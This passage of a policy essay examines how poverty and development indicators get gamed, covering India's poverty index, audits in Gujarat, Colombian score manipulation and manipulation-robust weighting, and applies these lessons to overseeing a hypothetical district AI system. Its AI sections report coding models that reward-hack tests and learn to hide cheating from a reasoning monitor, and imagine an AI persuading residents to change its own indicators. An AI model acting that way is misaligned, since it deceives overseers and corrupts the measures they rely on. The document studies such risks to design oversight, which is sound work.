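The first column gives the share of people for the first three periods and the share of households for the last, but the pattern is clear. By 2015–16 the household bank-account indicator had little room left to improve, even though almost half of women had no account of their own to use, so it overstated women's access to banking. Over the next eight years that access improved greatly, but the index barely reflected it.

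### How much the definitions matter

NITI Aayog chose the indicators and the cutoff, and other choices might have produced a different fall. In *Assumptions Matter*, Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) recalculated the index from the same surveys and objected most strongly to the maternal-health indicator. A household counts as deprived on this indicator if a woman who gave birth in the past five years had fewer than four antenatal visits or no trained help at the birth. In 2019–21, 75 per cent of households had no birth in the previous five years, so they automatically counted as not deprived. As families have fewer children, the indicator can improve without any change in the care available to women.

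Krishnan and colleagues instead counted a household as deprived if any woman of reproductive age had moderate or severe anaemia, which raises the risk of death in childbirth. They also widened the definition of poor housing and included people whom NITI Aayog had dropped because of missing data.

| | 2015–16 | 2019–21 | People who left poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog | 25% | 15% | 135.5 million |
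| Moderate or severe anaemia | 28.3% | 21.6% | 72 million |

Poverty still fell, but only about half as many people left it, and it rose in Delhi and Punjab. However, the result depends heavily on which cases of anaemia are counted. When Krishnan and colleagues counted only severe anaemia, they got almost the same headcounts as NITI Aayog, so changing how they treated housing and missing data made little difference.

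Anaemia is also a doubtful replacement. It partly reflects a woman's health but not whether she could see a midwife, which is closer to the capability in question. Experts quoted in The Indian Express' *Key health and population indicators, anaemia data* think finger-prick tests can overestimate anaemia. But an overestimate in both surveys wouldn't explain the increase between them, which is a real warning.

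Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall in poverty mainly to bank accounts, drinking water, sanitation, electricity and cooking fuel, which government schemes can deliver to whole regions. By the weighted shares above, these five account for 52 per cent of the improvement, so "mainly" is only just accurate. Nutrition alone contributed 21 per cent, and a ministry cannot deliver that just by installing infrastructure.

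The cutoff matters even more for the level of poverty. *An Objective Machine Learning Redesign of India’s Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Bonnerjee, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses a clustering method that splits households into two groups as different from each other as possible. Applied to the official deprivation scores, the method lowers the cutoff from 0.33 to 0.22, which raises the headcount from 14.4 to 29.9 per cent and the index by 69 per cent. A second version also drops the official weights, giving a cutoff of 0.24, a headcount of 35.6 per cent and an index 127 per cent higher.

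Bonnerjee's conclusion that India's progress is overstated doesn't follow from the calculations, which use only the 2019–21 survey. A lower cutoff would have raised the figure for 2015–16 too. The clustering method also can't determine how much deprivation is too much. It divides households where their scores differ most, so it would put some in the better-off group even in a country where nearly everyone was deprived. The paper does show that a great many Indian households are just below the official line, and that calling them "not poor" depends on a convention.

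### The latest survey

The government released the next NFHS round, for 2023–24, on 29 May 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Some of India’s health, social gains have percolated down to district-level* (2026) reports that provisional district figures followed in August. Some of the results support the index's defenders. The share of mothers with at least four antenatal visits rose from 58.5 to 65.2 per cent, and the share of births with skilled help rose from 89.4 to 91.3 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *Country Registers Progress In Health, Nutrition And Social Development Indicators* (2026). These two measures make up the maternal-health indicator, and both cover only women who gave birth, so falling fertility can't explain the gains.

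NDTV's *India Has Recorded Progress In Health, Nutrition And Social Development* reports that stunting among children under five fell from 35.5 to 29.3 per cent. But the share of underweight children hardly changed, and the share of underweight women rose from 18.7 to 19.7 per cent. The index counts a household as deprived in nutrition if even one member is undernourished, so it is unclear which way that indicator has moved.

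The survey doesn't yet show what happened to access to toilets and clean cooking fuel. Mathur (2026), in *Anaemia, IMR, MMR, clean fuel use*, lists 43 indicators that the new fact sheet leaves out, including improved sanitation, clean fuel and anaemia. The article also lists 13 that the fact sheet adds, including whether anyone in the household has a bank account. The bank account indicator measures possession and is close to its maximum, while tens of millions of households were still deprived on the omitted sanitation and fuel indicators.

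Sources in the health ministry told The Indian Express that the omissions were "data harmonisation", since other official surveys cover sanitation and fuel. A separate survey will measure anaemia from venous blood, which should be more accurate but can't be compared with the earlier figures. The omissions don't prove that the ministry had another motive, though its suspension of the survey institute's director in 2023 may make readers suspect one. The detailed report may restore some of the data. Until it appears, the 11.28 per cent for 2022–23 remains a projection. Even the global MPI's figure of 238 million poor people in India, which Mahapatra reports for 2024, comes from applying the 2019–21 rate to a larger population.

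### What the assets did for people

Even regular use of a toilet or a stove doesn't guarantee a healthier or freer life. NITI Aayog credits LPG with protecting women from chronic lung disease and freeing them from collecting firewood, but cites no study. Randomized trials of all three assets have had mixed results, though none tested the government's current schemes.

In 2014 Thomas Clasen and colleagues published a trial of an earlier sanitation programme in 100 villages in Odisha. The programme raised the share of households with a latrine from 9 to 63 per cent, but young children had diarrhoea about as often as those in villages without the programme. The researchers concluded that programmes must aim to increase latrine use as well as coverage. In 2022 Clasen and another team reported on 3,200 pregnant women in India and three other countries. Half of them received a gas stove and free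 fuel, so they did not have to buy refills. They were exposed to about two thirds less fine smoke than the other women, but their babies were not significantly heavier. Neither result rules out other benefits, such as privacy, safety or time.

The trial of bank accounts is the most relevant to freedom. *On Her Own Account* (2021), by Field, Pande and colleagues, reports a trial that gave accounts to women in rural Madhya Pradesh. Some also received training and had their wages from public work paid directly into their own account instead of their husband's. These women took more paid work than women who received only an account, both in the public programme and for private employers. Three years later they also had more liberal views about whether women should work. Control over their wages widened their options, and a count of accounts doesn't measure that control.

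On this evidence, the household bank account was the weakest indicator of capability, and the survey question about women's own use of accounts was much better. Falling birth rates distort the maternal health indicator, although the care itself improved. The sanitation and cooking fuel indicators tracked real changes in how people live more closely than the official declarations did, but they are poor evidence of better health. The share of people living in a household affected by child mortality fell from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent, and this fall and the decline in stunting are harder to dismiss. Child survival and healthy growth are functionings, but hardly any parent would choose to forgo them, so these improvements almost certainly mean that families have gained a real freedom.

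## Can audits and gaming-aware scoring keep the data honest?

In India, bank staff could improve a figure with one-rupee deposits because they knew exactly what officials were counting. A household survey exposed the false claims about toilets because the sanitation ministry didn't run it. Designers of indicators have tried to apply both lessons by making scores harder to exploit and taking measurement away from whoever gains from a good result. Four field studies, three of them randomized, suggest how well this works with people. Researchers have begun to test similar ideas on AI systems, mostly in coding tasks.

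### Four strategies and their costs

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses ways to limit the damage from the mechanisms he described with Garrabrant. One is secrecy, because people can't game a metric they don't know. In an exam, for example, pupils know the subject but not the questions, so their best plan is to learn the subject. Secrecy fails if people don't understand the goal, because they then have nothing to aim at. It also becomes less effective as people notice who gets rewarded, and managers who know the metric may help others cheat. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for measures that are used once and then replaced.

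Randomization leaves part of the scoring to chance. A district could publish ten indicators and draw three at the end of the year to decide each school's grant, so that gaming any one of them would help only three times in ten. But a school that had worked hard on the other seven would get nothing for that work, and might reasonably call the draw unfair. Random weights also fit the goal less well than deliberately chosen weights.

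Diversification means adding measures. If a school's score depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, art and science don't affect it, and Manheim argues that even a crude measure of the missing subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them. But added measures make the score more complex. Teachers may lose track of what matters most, and designers have to work out how people could game each new measure. Adding measures also doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. For example, a school that cheats on two tests can cheat the same way if it has to give six.

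If evaluators choose the metric after seeing the results, they can ignore figures that people have plainly gamed. However, rewards then arrive late, and evaluators can favour their friends. Manheim proposes limiting them to dropping or reweighting parts of an index they published beforehand, and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party.

### Colombian scores just below the line

Colombia's experience supports the case for secrecy. Its municipalities interview households about things like housing, possessions and schooling, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Poorer households score lower. The score, which is separate from the national poverty targets, determines who gets benefits. In towns, the cutoff for many programmes was 47.

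Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that in the early years the scores were distributed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, many more households scored just below 47 than just above it. Real poverty doesn't change abruptly at an administrative line. This gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were exchanging benefits for votes. According to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the manipulation was worth 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

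Camacho and Conover didn't run an experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason for a cliff to appear at that score at that time. They also found that, before the cliff appeared, some local politicians had been timing the interviews around elections. So controlling when a survey took place was useful even to people who didn't yet know the formula.

### Auditors the plants didn't choose

Gujarat, in western India, requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad readings. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the arrangement in several ways at once:

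- Auditors were assigned to plants at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, much like the Colombian scores. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

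Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. Rechecks can be rare if the penalty is high enough. If inspectors recheck one reading in 20, an auditor who cares only about money will stop falsifying readings once the penalty exceeds 20 times the gain.

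### Televisions in Indonesia

An indicator can also change what people own. A family might put off buying a television for fear of losing benefits, which would lower its living standard. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, tested this during an Indonesian census of 25 million households that the government used to decide who was eligible for aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included extra questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards.

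In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported 16 per cent fewer televisions, though the difference later faded. Television sales hadn't changed, and neither had actual ownership of SIM cards. People had apparently hidden their televisions from the interviewers, which the researchers could tell by comparing the answers with sales records.

The result is reassuring about ordinary families, who didn't know how many points they would lose for owning a television. Colombian officials, who had the formula and each handled thousands of records, did far more damage. An AI system that manages a district's registers is much closer to the officials' position.

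### Weights that allow for faking

Audits and sales records reveal false answers, but they don't help if a lender favours people who make many phone calls and applicants respond by making more. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) handle this much as Hennessy and Goodhart do, by choosing weights that allow for people's reactions. In their model, as with the school that inflated its score, each person changes a behaviour by its weight divided by a measure of how hard it is to change.

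If faking raised everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the designer could subtract that amount. People would still waste effort, but the predictions would be as good as before. Predictions get worse when some people can fake more easily than others, because a high score may then belong to a deserving applicant or a skilled faker.

Suppose a district estimates the quality of its schools from the attendance they report and from an exam that outsiders mark. The two indicators are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and

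quality = 1.4 × attendance + 1 × exam result

These weights come from a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, in which the second indicator is eight times as costly to fake as the first. For simplicity, suppose that half the schools never fake, and the other half can raise attendance by *m* at a cost of m²/2, or exam results by *m* at a cost of 8m²/2. If the district uses the true weights, a faking school raises its attendance by 1.4 and its exam results by 1/8. This adds 1.4² + 1²/8, or about 2.1 points, to its score. True quality has a standard deviation of only 1.7, so a mediocre school that fakes will look excellent.

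A robust rule instead uses the weights *v* and *w* that give the smallest average squared error after schools have reacted:

error = (1.4 − v)² + (1 − w)² + (v² + w²/8)²/4

The first two terms are the error from using weights other than the true ones. The last is the error that remains after the district subtracts the average inflation, because it doesn't know which schools have faked their data. The total error is smallest when both weights are about 0.94. Attendance loses a third of its weight because it is easy to fake, while the exam loses only 6 per cent.

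| Rule | Weights (attendance, exam) | Error if nobody fakes | Error if half fake | Error if faking costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.40, 1.00 | 0 | 1.09 | 109 |
| Robust | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 25 |
| Robust, with the new costs | 0.23, 0.61 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Same score for every school | 0, 0 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.96 |

The robust rule is slightly worse if nobody fakes and much better if half the schools do. The last column shows that if new software makes faking ten times easier and the district keeps its old robust weights, it would do better to ignore both indicators and give every school the same score.

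Common statistical remedies can make things worse. LASSO, a method that shrinks weights and discards weak predictors, would drop the exam first because it predicts less well in honest data. Regular retraining can also fail. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, with three behaviours, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on honest data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the manipulated data reduced the error to 1,491, but it rose to 4,215 in the next round, and the rule was still swinging between extremes after a thousand rounds. The robust rule had an error of 6.9.

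### Phone calls in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 people in and around Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the lending apps many Kenyans use, which base credit scores on similar data. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their habits. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text, which let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app classified them as having a high income or some other trait. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary or a robust rule, and whether participants saw the formula.

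The study's online appendix, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), gives the weights for estimating income, in shillings per call or text. A higher cost means the behaviour is harder to change.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Ordinary weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.499 | −0.101 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.141 | Not used |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | Not used | −0.120 |
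| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.657 | 0.531 |

The weight on texts sent falls by 80 per cent, while the weight on calls, which are about 14 times as costly to change, falls by 19 per cent.

Showing people the formula reduced the ordinary rules' performance by 23 per cent, but the robust rules' performance by only 9.3 per cent. With standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, the advantage is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Both kinds of rule were poor at predicting income to begin with. In the 2020 version of the study, a dozen phone behaviours explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. The experiment is good evidence that robust weights work better than ordinary ones when people know the formula, but a lender would need better data before relying on them.

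### Indicators the system isn't scored on

The simplest way to apply secrecy to an AI system is to hold out an indicator, meaning that operators measure it but leave it out of the system's objective. If the district's system is scored on years of schooling, operators could give a reading test to a random sample of fifteen-year-olds. If schooling rises by a year but reading scores stay the same, the extra year probably taught students little. The unaided exam in the Turkish trial would have served as the held-out indicator for a system scored on practice results.

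A held-out indicator loses its value if developers train on it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model at OpenAI on coding tasks, and it learned to pass tests without solving the problems. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95 per cent of the instances of two widespread cheats, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The researchers then penalized the model whenever the reasoning monitor found signs of cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

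Operators can cause the same problem without any explicit penalty. Suppose a bad system has a 10 per cent chance of passing a held-out test by luck. If operators retrain and retest after each failure, the chance that a bad version passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. They should therefore use the held-out indicator rarely and replace it after a failure that leads to retraining. This fits Manheim's advice about secret metrics, but it is expensive because each replacement needs fresh data.

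Hiding a measure also takes away useful feedback. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. The district could adapt the impossible task by watching a figure that cannot honestly rise, such as enrolment at a closed school. This would catch only false records, but it would cost almost nothing.

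### Surveys the system can't schedule

The Gujarat reforms suggest that the AI system shouldn't choose a survey's interviewers, sample or date. If it knew that interviews about free time were planned for March, it could send residents cheerful messages about their leisure in February. Spreading interviews at random over the year would remove the timing advantage that Colombian politicians had.

Random dates don't protect against a system that influences residents all year round. Operators could detect this influence by randomly selecting some residents for the system never to contact, and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If the contacted residents report more free hours but payroll records show that both groups work the same number of hours, the messages have probably changed the answers. The comparison would serve the same purpose as the sales records in Indonesia. However,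 the residents left out would lose whatever real help the system gives.

The questions used to check the system should be separate from those used to decide who gets a benefit. Otherwise families have their own reason to slant their answers, and operators can't tell whether the system or the families caused a change in the answers.

### Looking for cheap tricks before adoption

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a metric, which means imagining how people would exploit it before anyone depends on it. Björkegren and colleagues did this in Nairobi by holding focus groups on the easiest ways to change each behaviour. At the start of the experiment, they discussed such methods with every participant, to resemble a world where people already knew the tricks.

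They also checked whether designers could simply ask people how hard each behaviour would be to change. Their fitted model predicts that an ordinary rule for income, once disclosed, would have a typical error of $3.88. A robust rule would have an error of $3.59 if based on the experiments and $3.64 if based on survey answers. Asking people would therefore give about four fifths of the benefit without months of experiments, although these figures are not field results.

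For the district, operators could have a separate AI system search a simulation for easy ways to raise each indicator and record how much effort each extra point takes. An indicator that is very easy to inflate should get little weight or none. The search has to cover what the deployed system could do, because that system may need far less effort than a head teacher. Moderate mistakes may be tolerable. In one simulation in the 2020 study, designers who overestimated the effort of faking by a factor of two, and also ignored how one kind of faking affects another, had an error of 10.8 instead of 1.9. The ordinary rule's error was 3,961. The table for the schools shows that a tenfold mistake is more serious, so operators would have to repeat the search whenever the system improved.

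Manheim warns against trying to close every loophole with a rule. In Manheim's example, a school counts classroom hours, so teachers may spend less time planning lessons. But if the school also prescribes hours for planning and every other useful activity, teachers can no longer decide what their own pupils need.

### Hidden criteria and empty change

Secrecy weakens democratic accountability. A family that is refused a benefit should be able to find out why, and voters can't judge a minister by indicators they have never heard of. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. The Kenyan results show that a robust formula can be public with a modest loss of accuracy. A random draw can be public too, if the list of indicators and the method of drawing are known in advance.

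Held-out indicators have to stay secret while they are in use, because an AI system that reads the news would otherwise learn about them. But officials needn't use them to make decisions about a particular family or school. The indicators are for checking the AI system, which isn't entitled to know how its operators check it. If officials publish each indicator and its results at the end of the year, the public still gets the information, but later.

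The other objection, that audits miss real but empty changes, still stands. The Gujarat audits helped so much because a pollution reading is close to the harm the regulator wanted to prevent, but auditors checking turnout under heavy fines would only confirm that people had voted. Changing the weights, by contrast, helped in Nairobi even though the calls and texts were real.

| Remedy | False reports | Real but empty change | Public criteria |
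|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Strong protection | None | Yes |
| Surveys outside the system's control | Strong protection | Only if they ask about options | Yes, except dates and sample |
| Robust weights | Partial, while cost estimates are current | Partial, on the same condition | Yes |
| Held-out indicators | Some protection | Good, if they are close to the capability | After use |

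A search before adoption would show that fines easily raise turnout, so a robust rule would give turnout a low weight. This would weaken the system's reason to propose fines, but also its reason to open polling stations. A held-out indicator could distinguish the two policies if it recorded how long residents take to reach a polling place, because a new station shortens that journey and a fine does not.

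## Who should hold and revise the indicators?

Someone has to choose the held-out indicator, set the weights and decide when a measure has stopped being useful. Whoever does this can protect the public from the AI system or make the system's results look better than they are. Independent experts, elected governments, the people affected and the system's operator all have some claim to the job.

Experts can't work out from their knowledge of measurement how much a year of schooling is worth compared with a clinic. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General, notes that weights based on expert or public consultation depend on how the questions are framed and whose views are heard. Deriving the weights from the data also involves value judgments, but leaves them unstated.

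Voters can hold a government accountable for how it chooses and revises the indicators, but the indicators also measure the government's own record. Residents know which options they lack, although some have stopped wanting them. The AI's operator has the fastest and most detailed data, which everyone else needs, but it has the weakest claim to decide because it gets paid when the figures rise.

One solution is to divide the work. In a paper finalized in September 2026, the diplomats leading the UN talks on the expert group's proposals leave political direction to member states and technical work to national statistical offices (United Nations, 2026). Elected politicians would decide which goals matter, and statisticians would measure how well a country is meeting them. This works only if politicians can't punish statisticians for their findings.

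### A suspended survey director

On 28 July 2023 India's health ministry suspended K.S. James, director of the institute that runs the National Family Health Survey, on which the national poverty index depends. Unnamed sources told The Wire (2023) that the government had earlier asked him to resign because it was unhappy with some of the survey's data. The survey had contradicted official claims about toilets and found that anaemia was rising. The Wire also reported that people at a meeting of the institute's council that February said the health minister had spoken harshly to James about the anaemia figures and asked whether they were part of a western conspiracy.

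The ministry gave a different reason. According to The Hindu, it said a committee had examined 35 complaints and found apparent irregularities in 11, mainly in appointments, hiring quotas and stock registers. It held James responsible for poor supervision and described the suspension as a way to keep the investigation fair, not as a punishment. In October the ministry revoked the suspension and, within an hour of reinstating him, accepted a resignation he had submitted in August on personal grounds. The Wire found that the ministry never published the committee's report.

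No one has established a link between the data and the suspension. The claim depends on anonymous accounts, and the ministry had released the last of the survey's results about twenty months earlier. But outsiders can't check the ministry's explanation either. A source at the institute disputed part of it, saying the director could not appoint academic staff alone. The ministry's most senior civil servant chairs the council that appoints them.

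Whatever the real reason, the suspension affected the people collecting data for the next survey. One official told The Wire that they had become "cautious", without explaining how. A professor at the institute said there was talk of dropping "uncomfortable indicators", and the 2026 fact sheet left out sanitation, clean fuel and anaemia, though ministry sources gave a technical reason. When a ministry removes a director without publishing its evidence, the next director has to guess which results are safe to report.

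### The World Bank's ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which Ravallion's minister had climbed by changing a few laws, suggests that an international organisation is no safer, even though no single government can suspend its researchers. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The World Bank (2021) paused the next edition, ordered reviews and audits, and ended the report in September 2021. The cause, according to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), was that insiders under pressure from national governments pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did.

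In the most prominent case, the 2018 edition ranked China 78th, but the Bank later calculated that it should have been 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. The external investigators alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had played a part in the higher ranking, which she denied. She was leading the IMF when their report appeared, and the IMF (2021) announced that its board would review the matter. That October, the board found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

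The governments in the ranking were also the Bank's shareholders, so the researchers were independent of each government but not of governments in general. Because the altered data was detected late, the Bank gave up the whole index, including data that nobody had altered. It later started a new index, Business Ready, and publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

### Mexico's missing second opinion

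A reform passed in November 2024 abolished several autonomous bodies in Mexico, including CONEVAL, which evaluated social policy and calculated poverty using surveys by the national statistics institute, INEGI. UNICEF's *A review of the use of multidimensional poverty measures* (2021) had cited Mexico as an example of a country where an autonomous body monitored poverty. In June 2025 the lower house voted 353 to 126 to transfer CONEVAL's functions to INEGI (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). INEGI took them over on 17 July, according to its announcement, reported in LatinNews' *Mexico’s Inegi to measure poverty* (2025).

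INEGI published its first poverty figures four weeks later. It states that it used CONEVAL's methodology, and its tables imply that poverty fell by about 7 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 per cent. Poverty had fallen by nearly 8 points in the previous two years, when CONEVAL still calculated the figures, which makes the sharp fall after the change of measuring body less suspicious. The Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia (2025), a group of think tanks, universities and civil organisations, praised INEGI's professionalism and accepted that poverty had fallen since 2016.

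The detailed figures also fit a rise in incomes, which the consortium singled out. Mexico counts people as poor if they have both a low income and at least one social deprivation, such as a lack of health care. The share with at least one deprivation fell by only 4 percentage points, from 65.7 to 61.7 per cent, while the share with enough income but at least one deprivation rose from 29.4 to 32.2 per cent. Many people apparently left poverty because they earned more, without gaining the services they lacked.

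So far, the closure hasn't visibly changed the method or distorted the results, but Mexico has lost a second opinion. In 2016 INEGI changed how it measured household income, and the income of poor Mexicans appeared to jump by a third. INEGI called the new method an improvement, but CONEVAL said publicly that the changes were not credible, as El Universal (2016) reported. On paper INEGI was the more independent of the two, since it was an autonomous institution and CONEVAL was a decentralized government agency. CONEVAL could still object because it knew the data well and didn't have to defend the survey. INEGI now produces both the survey and the poverty rate, so a similar objection would have to come from inside INEGI or from outsiders with less access.

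### Sen and Nussbaum on lists

In all three cases, people who measure an agreed set of things come under pressure. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should decide what belongs in the set.

Sen (2004) argues in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* that theorists shouldn't fix one list of capabilities for every society and purpose. He doesn't object to lists themselves, and he helped design the HDI, which uses a very short one. But a list for comparing countries may not suit a city that wants to help disabled residents. What matters also changes over time. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic schooling and health. Communicating over the internet has since become important too, and no theorist in 1947 could have listed it. Sen also thinks people often discover what they value by discussing it, so a list that theorists settle beforehand would cut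 the discussion short.

Nussbaum defends her own list of ten central capabilities. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she replies that freedom in general is too vague a goal for a theory of justice. Some freedoms are valuable, some are trivial, and some, such as a polluter's freedom to foul a river, are harmful. A theory that doesn't distinguish between them can't specify what a government owes its citizens. She also worries that where preferences are adaptive, public discussion may produce an undemanding list. Nussbaum therefore wants constitutions to guarantee a minimum level of each capability, so that a passing majority can't easily remove the guarantee.

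The two positions are closer than they first appear. Nussbaum describes her list as open to revision and lets each country specify the items in its own way. Sen doesn't count every majority decision as public reasoning, since good reasoning requires open debate and a hearing for minorities. They differ mainly in their starting point, because Nussbaum would make people argue for removing a capability and Sen would make them argue for including it.

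Much of the district's dispute becomes easier to resolve if officials separate capabilities from indicators. "Being able to take part in politics" could stay on the list for fifty years while its indicator changes from turnout to the distance to a polling station. The capabilities also need an occasional review, as Sen's example of the internet shows, but the indicators become unreliable much sooner, especially if an AI system is searching for ways to raise them.

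### Indicators that stopped moving

Colombia now faces this problem. When its statistics office, DANE, published the 2025 poverty figures in April 2026, the director, Piedad Urdinola, said the office was reviewing a redesign of the index. She told reporters that several dimensions were stagnating at very low levels and that some areas showed no movement at all (Thompson, 2026, *Colombia Recorded 5.2 Million People Living in Multidimensional Poverty in 2025*). DANE has not decided on a redesign and plans to discuss it with its committee of experts.

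Infobae's *Cientos de miles de colombianos salieron de la pobreza en 2025* (2026) reports that child labour went from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent of households and poor wall materials from 2.1 to 2.2 per cent, neither a statistically significant change. Together these two indicators make up 9 per cent of the index's weight. Both have little room to improve, so a ministry that wants to lower the index has to concentrate on the indicators that can still fall, which puts those under more pressure.

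However, national averages can make an indicator look less needed than it is. In the remote department of Vichada, 55.2 per cent of people were still poor in 2025, after the rate fell 15 points in one year. Among people in households with an Indigenous head, the rate was 37.9 per cent. A redesign based on the national figures could drop indicators that still describe these people's lives.

Dropping an indicator also removes a safeguard, since child labour could return without affecting the index. DANE could instead give child labour no weight but keep publishing the rate, and the government could require a ministry to explain any rise above, say, 2 per cent.

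A redesign would also change how many people count as poor, because stricter standards would immediately raise the rate and looser ones would lower it. Any government therefore has an interest in both the content and the timing of a redesign. Colombia has some protection against this. The planning department set the poverty goals and designed the index, but DANE took over the calculation in 2012. The policy document that made DANE responsible also created the committee of experts to guarantee transparent, comparable and stable methods, according to DANE's *Pobreza monetaria (PM) y Pobreza multidimensional (IPM)*.

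The separation isn't complete. A joint statement by the committee and DANE (2026) explains that the planning department still took part in validating the 2025 results before DANE published them. This may catch errors, but it also gives the department that wrote the goals a chance to dispute the figures in private. The lack of a timetable is a bigger problem. Colombian officials presented a redesign process in October 2019, and more than six years later the director was still announcing a review.

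### Thirty-one indicators at the United Nations

Governments are also discussing revision at the UN. In May 2026, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators to be used alongside gross domestic product. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals. The rest include life satisfaction, loneliness and trust, and the list also contains a multidimensional poverty index. Each country would adapt the list to its own priorities, which respects local differences but also lets a government choose some of the measures of its own performance. The group therefore asks universities and civil organisations to publish their own analyses of subjects where governments may have a conflict of interest, such as human rights and inequality. It also holds that some violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, cannot be meaningfully reduced to numbers.

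The group could not agree on a headline index. It describes two options, one that adjusts household income for inequality and one that also lowers the result for poor health or a damaged environment. States also remain divided, and some want no headline number, some want a few, and some want only one. This disagreement may be useful, because a single official number would be the easiest to copy into an AI system's objective.

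The group recommends a standing body of experts under the UN Statistical Commission to assess and refine the indicators regularly. Its work would include considering the effects of new technology, since the group expects AI to affect every area of the framework and perhaps to change how people define progress. The September paper leaves the form of governance open. Talks towards a General Assembly resolution are due to resume on 10 November 2026.

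Slowness is a weakness of any such arrangement. Figures for several of the indicators appear two to four years late, although the group wants figures for all of them at least once a year. An AI system could change its methods many times before anyone saw the first results.

### An influenced public or a stale list

An AI system makes Sen's position harder to defend because it can take part in the public reasoning. Suppose the district lets residents vote on its indicators, and one proposal is to measure satisfaction with the system's booking service instead of free hours. If 44 per cent already support the proposal and the system persuades one in eight of the others, it passes with 51 per cent. The system could persuade them with true stories about convenient appointments, so an inspector would find no false record. The new indicator would also give the system more reason to influence how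 residents feel, and that influence would make the next vote easier to win.

Given Hackenburg and colleagues' results on persuasion, persuading one in eight voters seems possible if the effect lasts until the vote. The system could also time its persuasion to the date of the vote.

Never changing the list would remove this opportunity, but the indicators would get easier to game each year. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody finds an easy way to inflate a given indicator. The table compares a fixed indicator with a set of four in which the district replaces the oldest every year. It assumes that each replacement is sound when introduced.

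| Yearly chance that someone finds a loophole | Fixed indicator still sound after 5 years | Fixed indicator still sound after 10 years | Average share still sound if the oldest of four is replaced yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 74% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 47% |

Rotation helps a great deal in both cases, and three of the four indicators stay the same from one year to the next, so officials can still follow trends. But when the system finds loopholes quickly, fewer than half of the indicators are sound even if one is replaced every year. If results also take two years to appear, a new indicator has only a one-in-four chance of still being sound by then. Rotation at this speed would also need a steady supply of good indicators, and most capabilities have only a few.

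### A stable core and a calendar

One compromise is to protect a small core and revise everything else on a schedule. The core would list the capabilities, such as health, learning, political participation and control over one's time. Each would need at least one indicator that is hard to change through persuasion, such as survival, an unaided reading test, the distance to a polling station or hours on the payroll. The district could require two votes, several years apart, to remove a capability from the core. This follows Nussbaum in making people argue for removing a capability rather than for keeping it, while the scheduled reviews allow additions such as Sen's example of internet access.

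Fixed dates matter because whoever can call a review will be tempted to call one when the figures are bad. Colombia's index shows that without dates a review may hardly happen at all. A few rules would make it harder to use a revision to hide a failure:

- The district publishes the old and new versions side by side for at least two years.
- Targets already in force continue to use the old version.
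- The operator may report a faulty indicator at any time, but it can't propose the replacement.
- Between reviews, officials may suspend payment for an indicator but may not add a new one.

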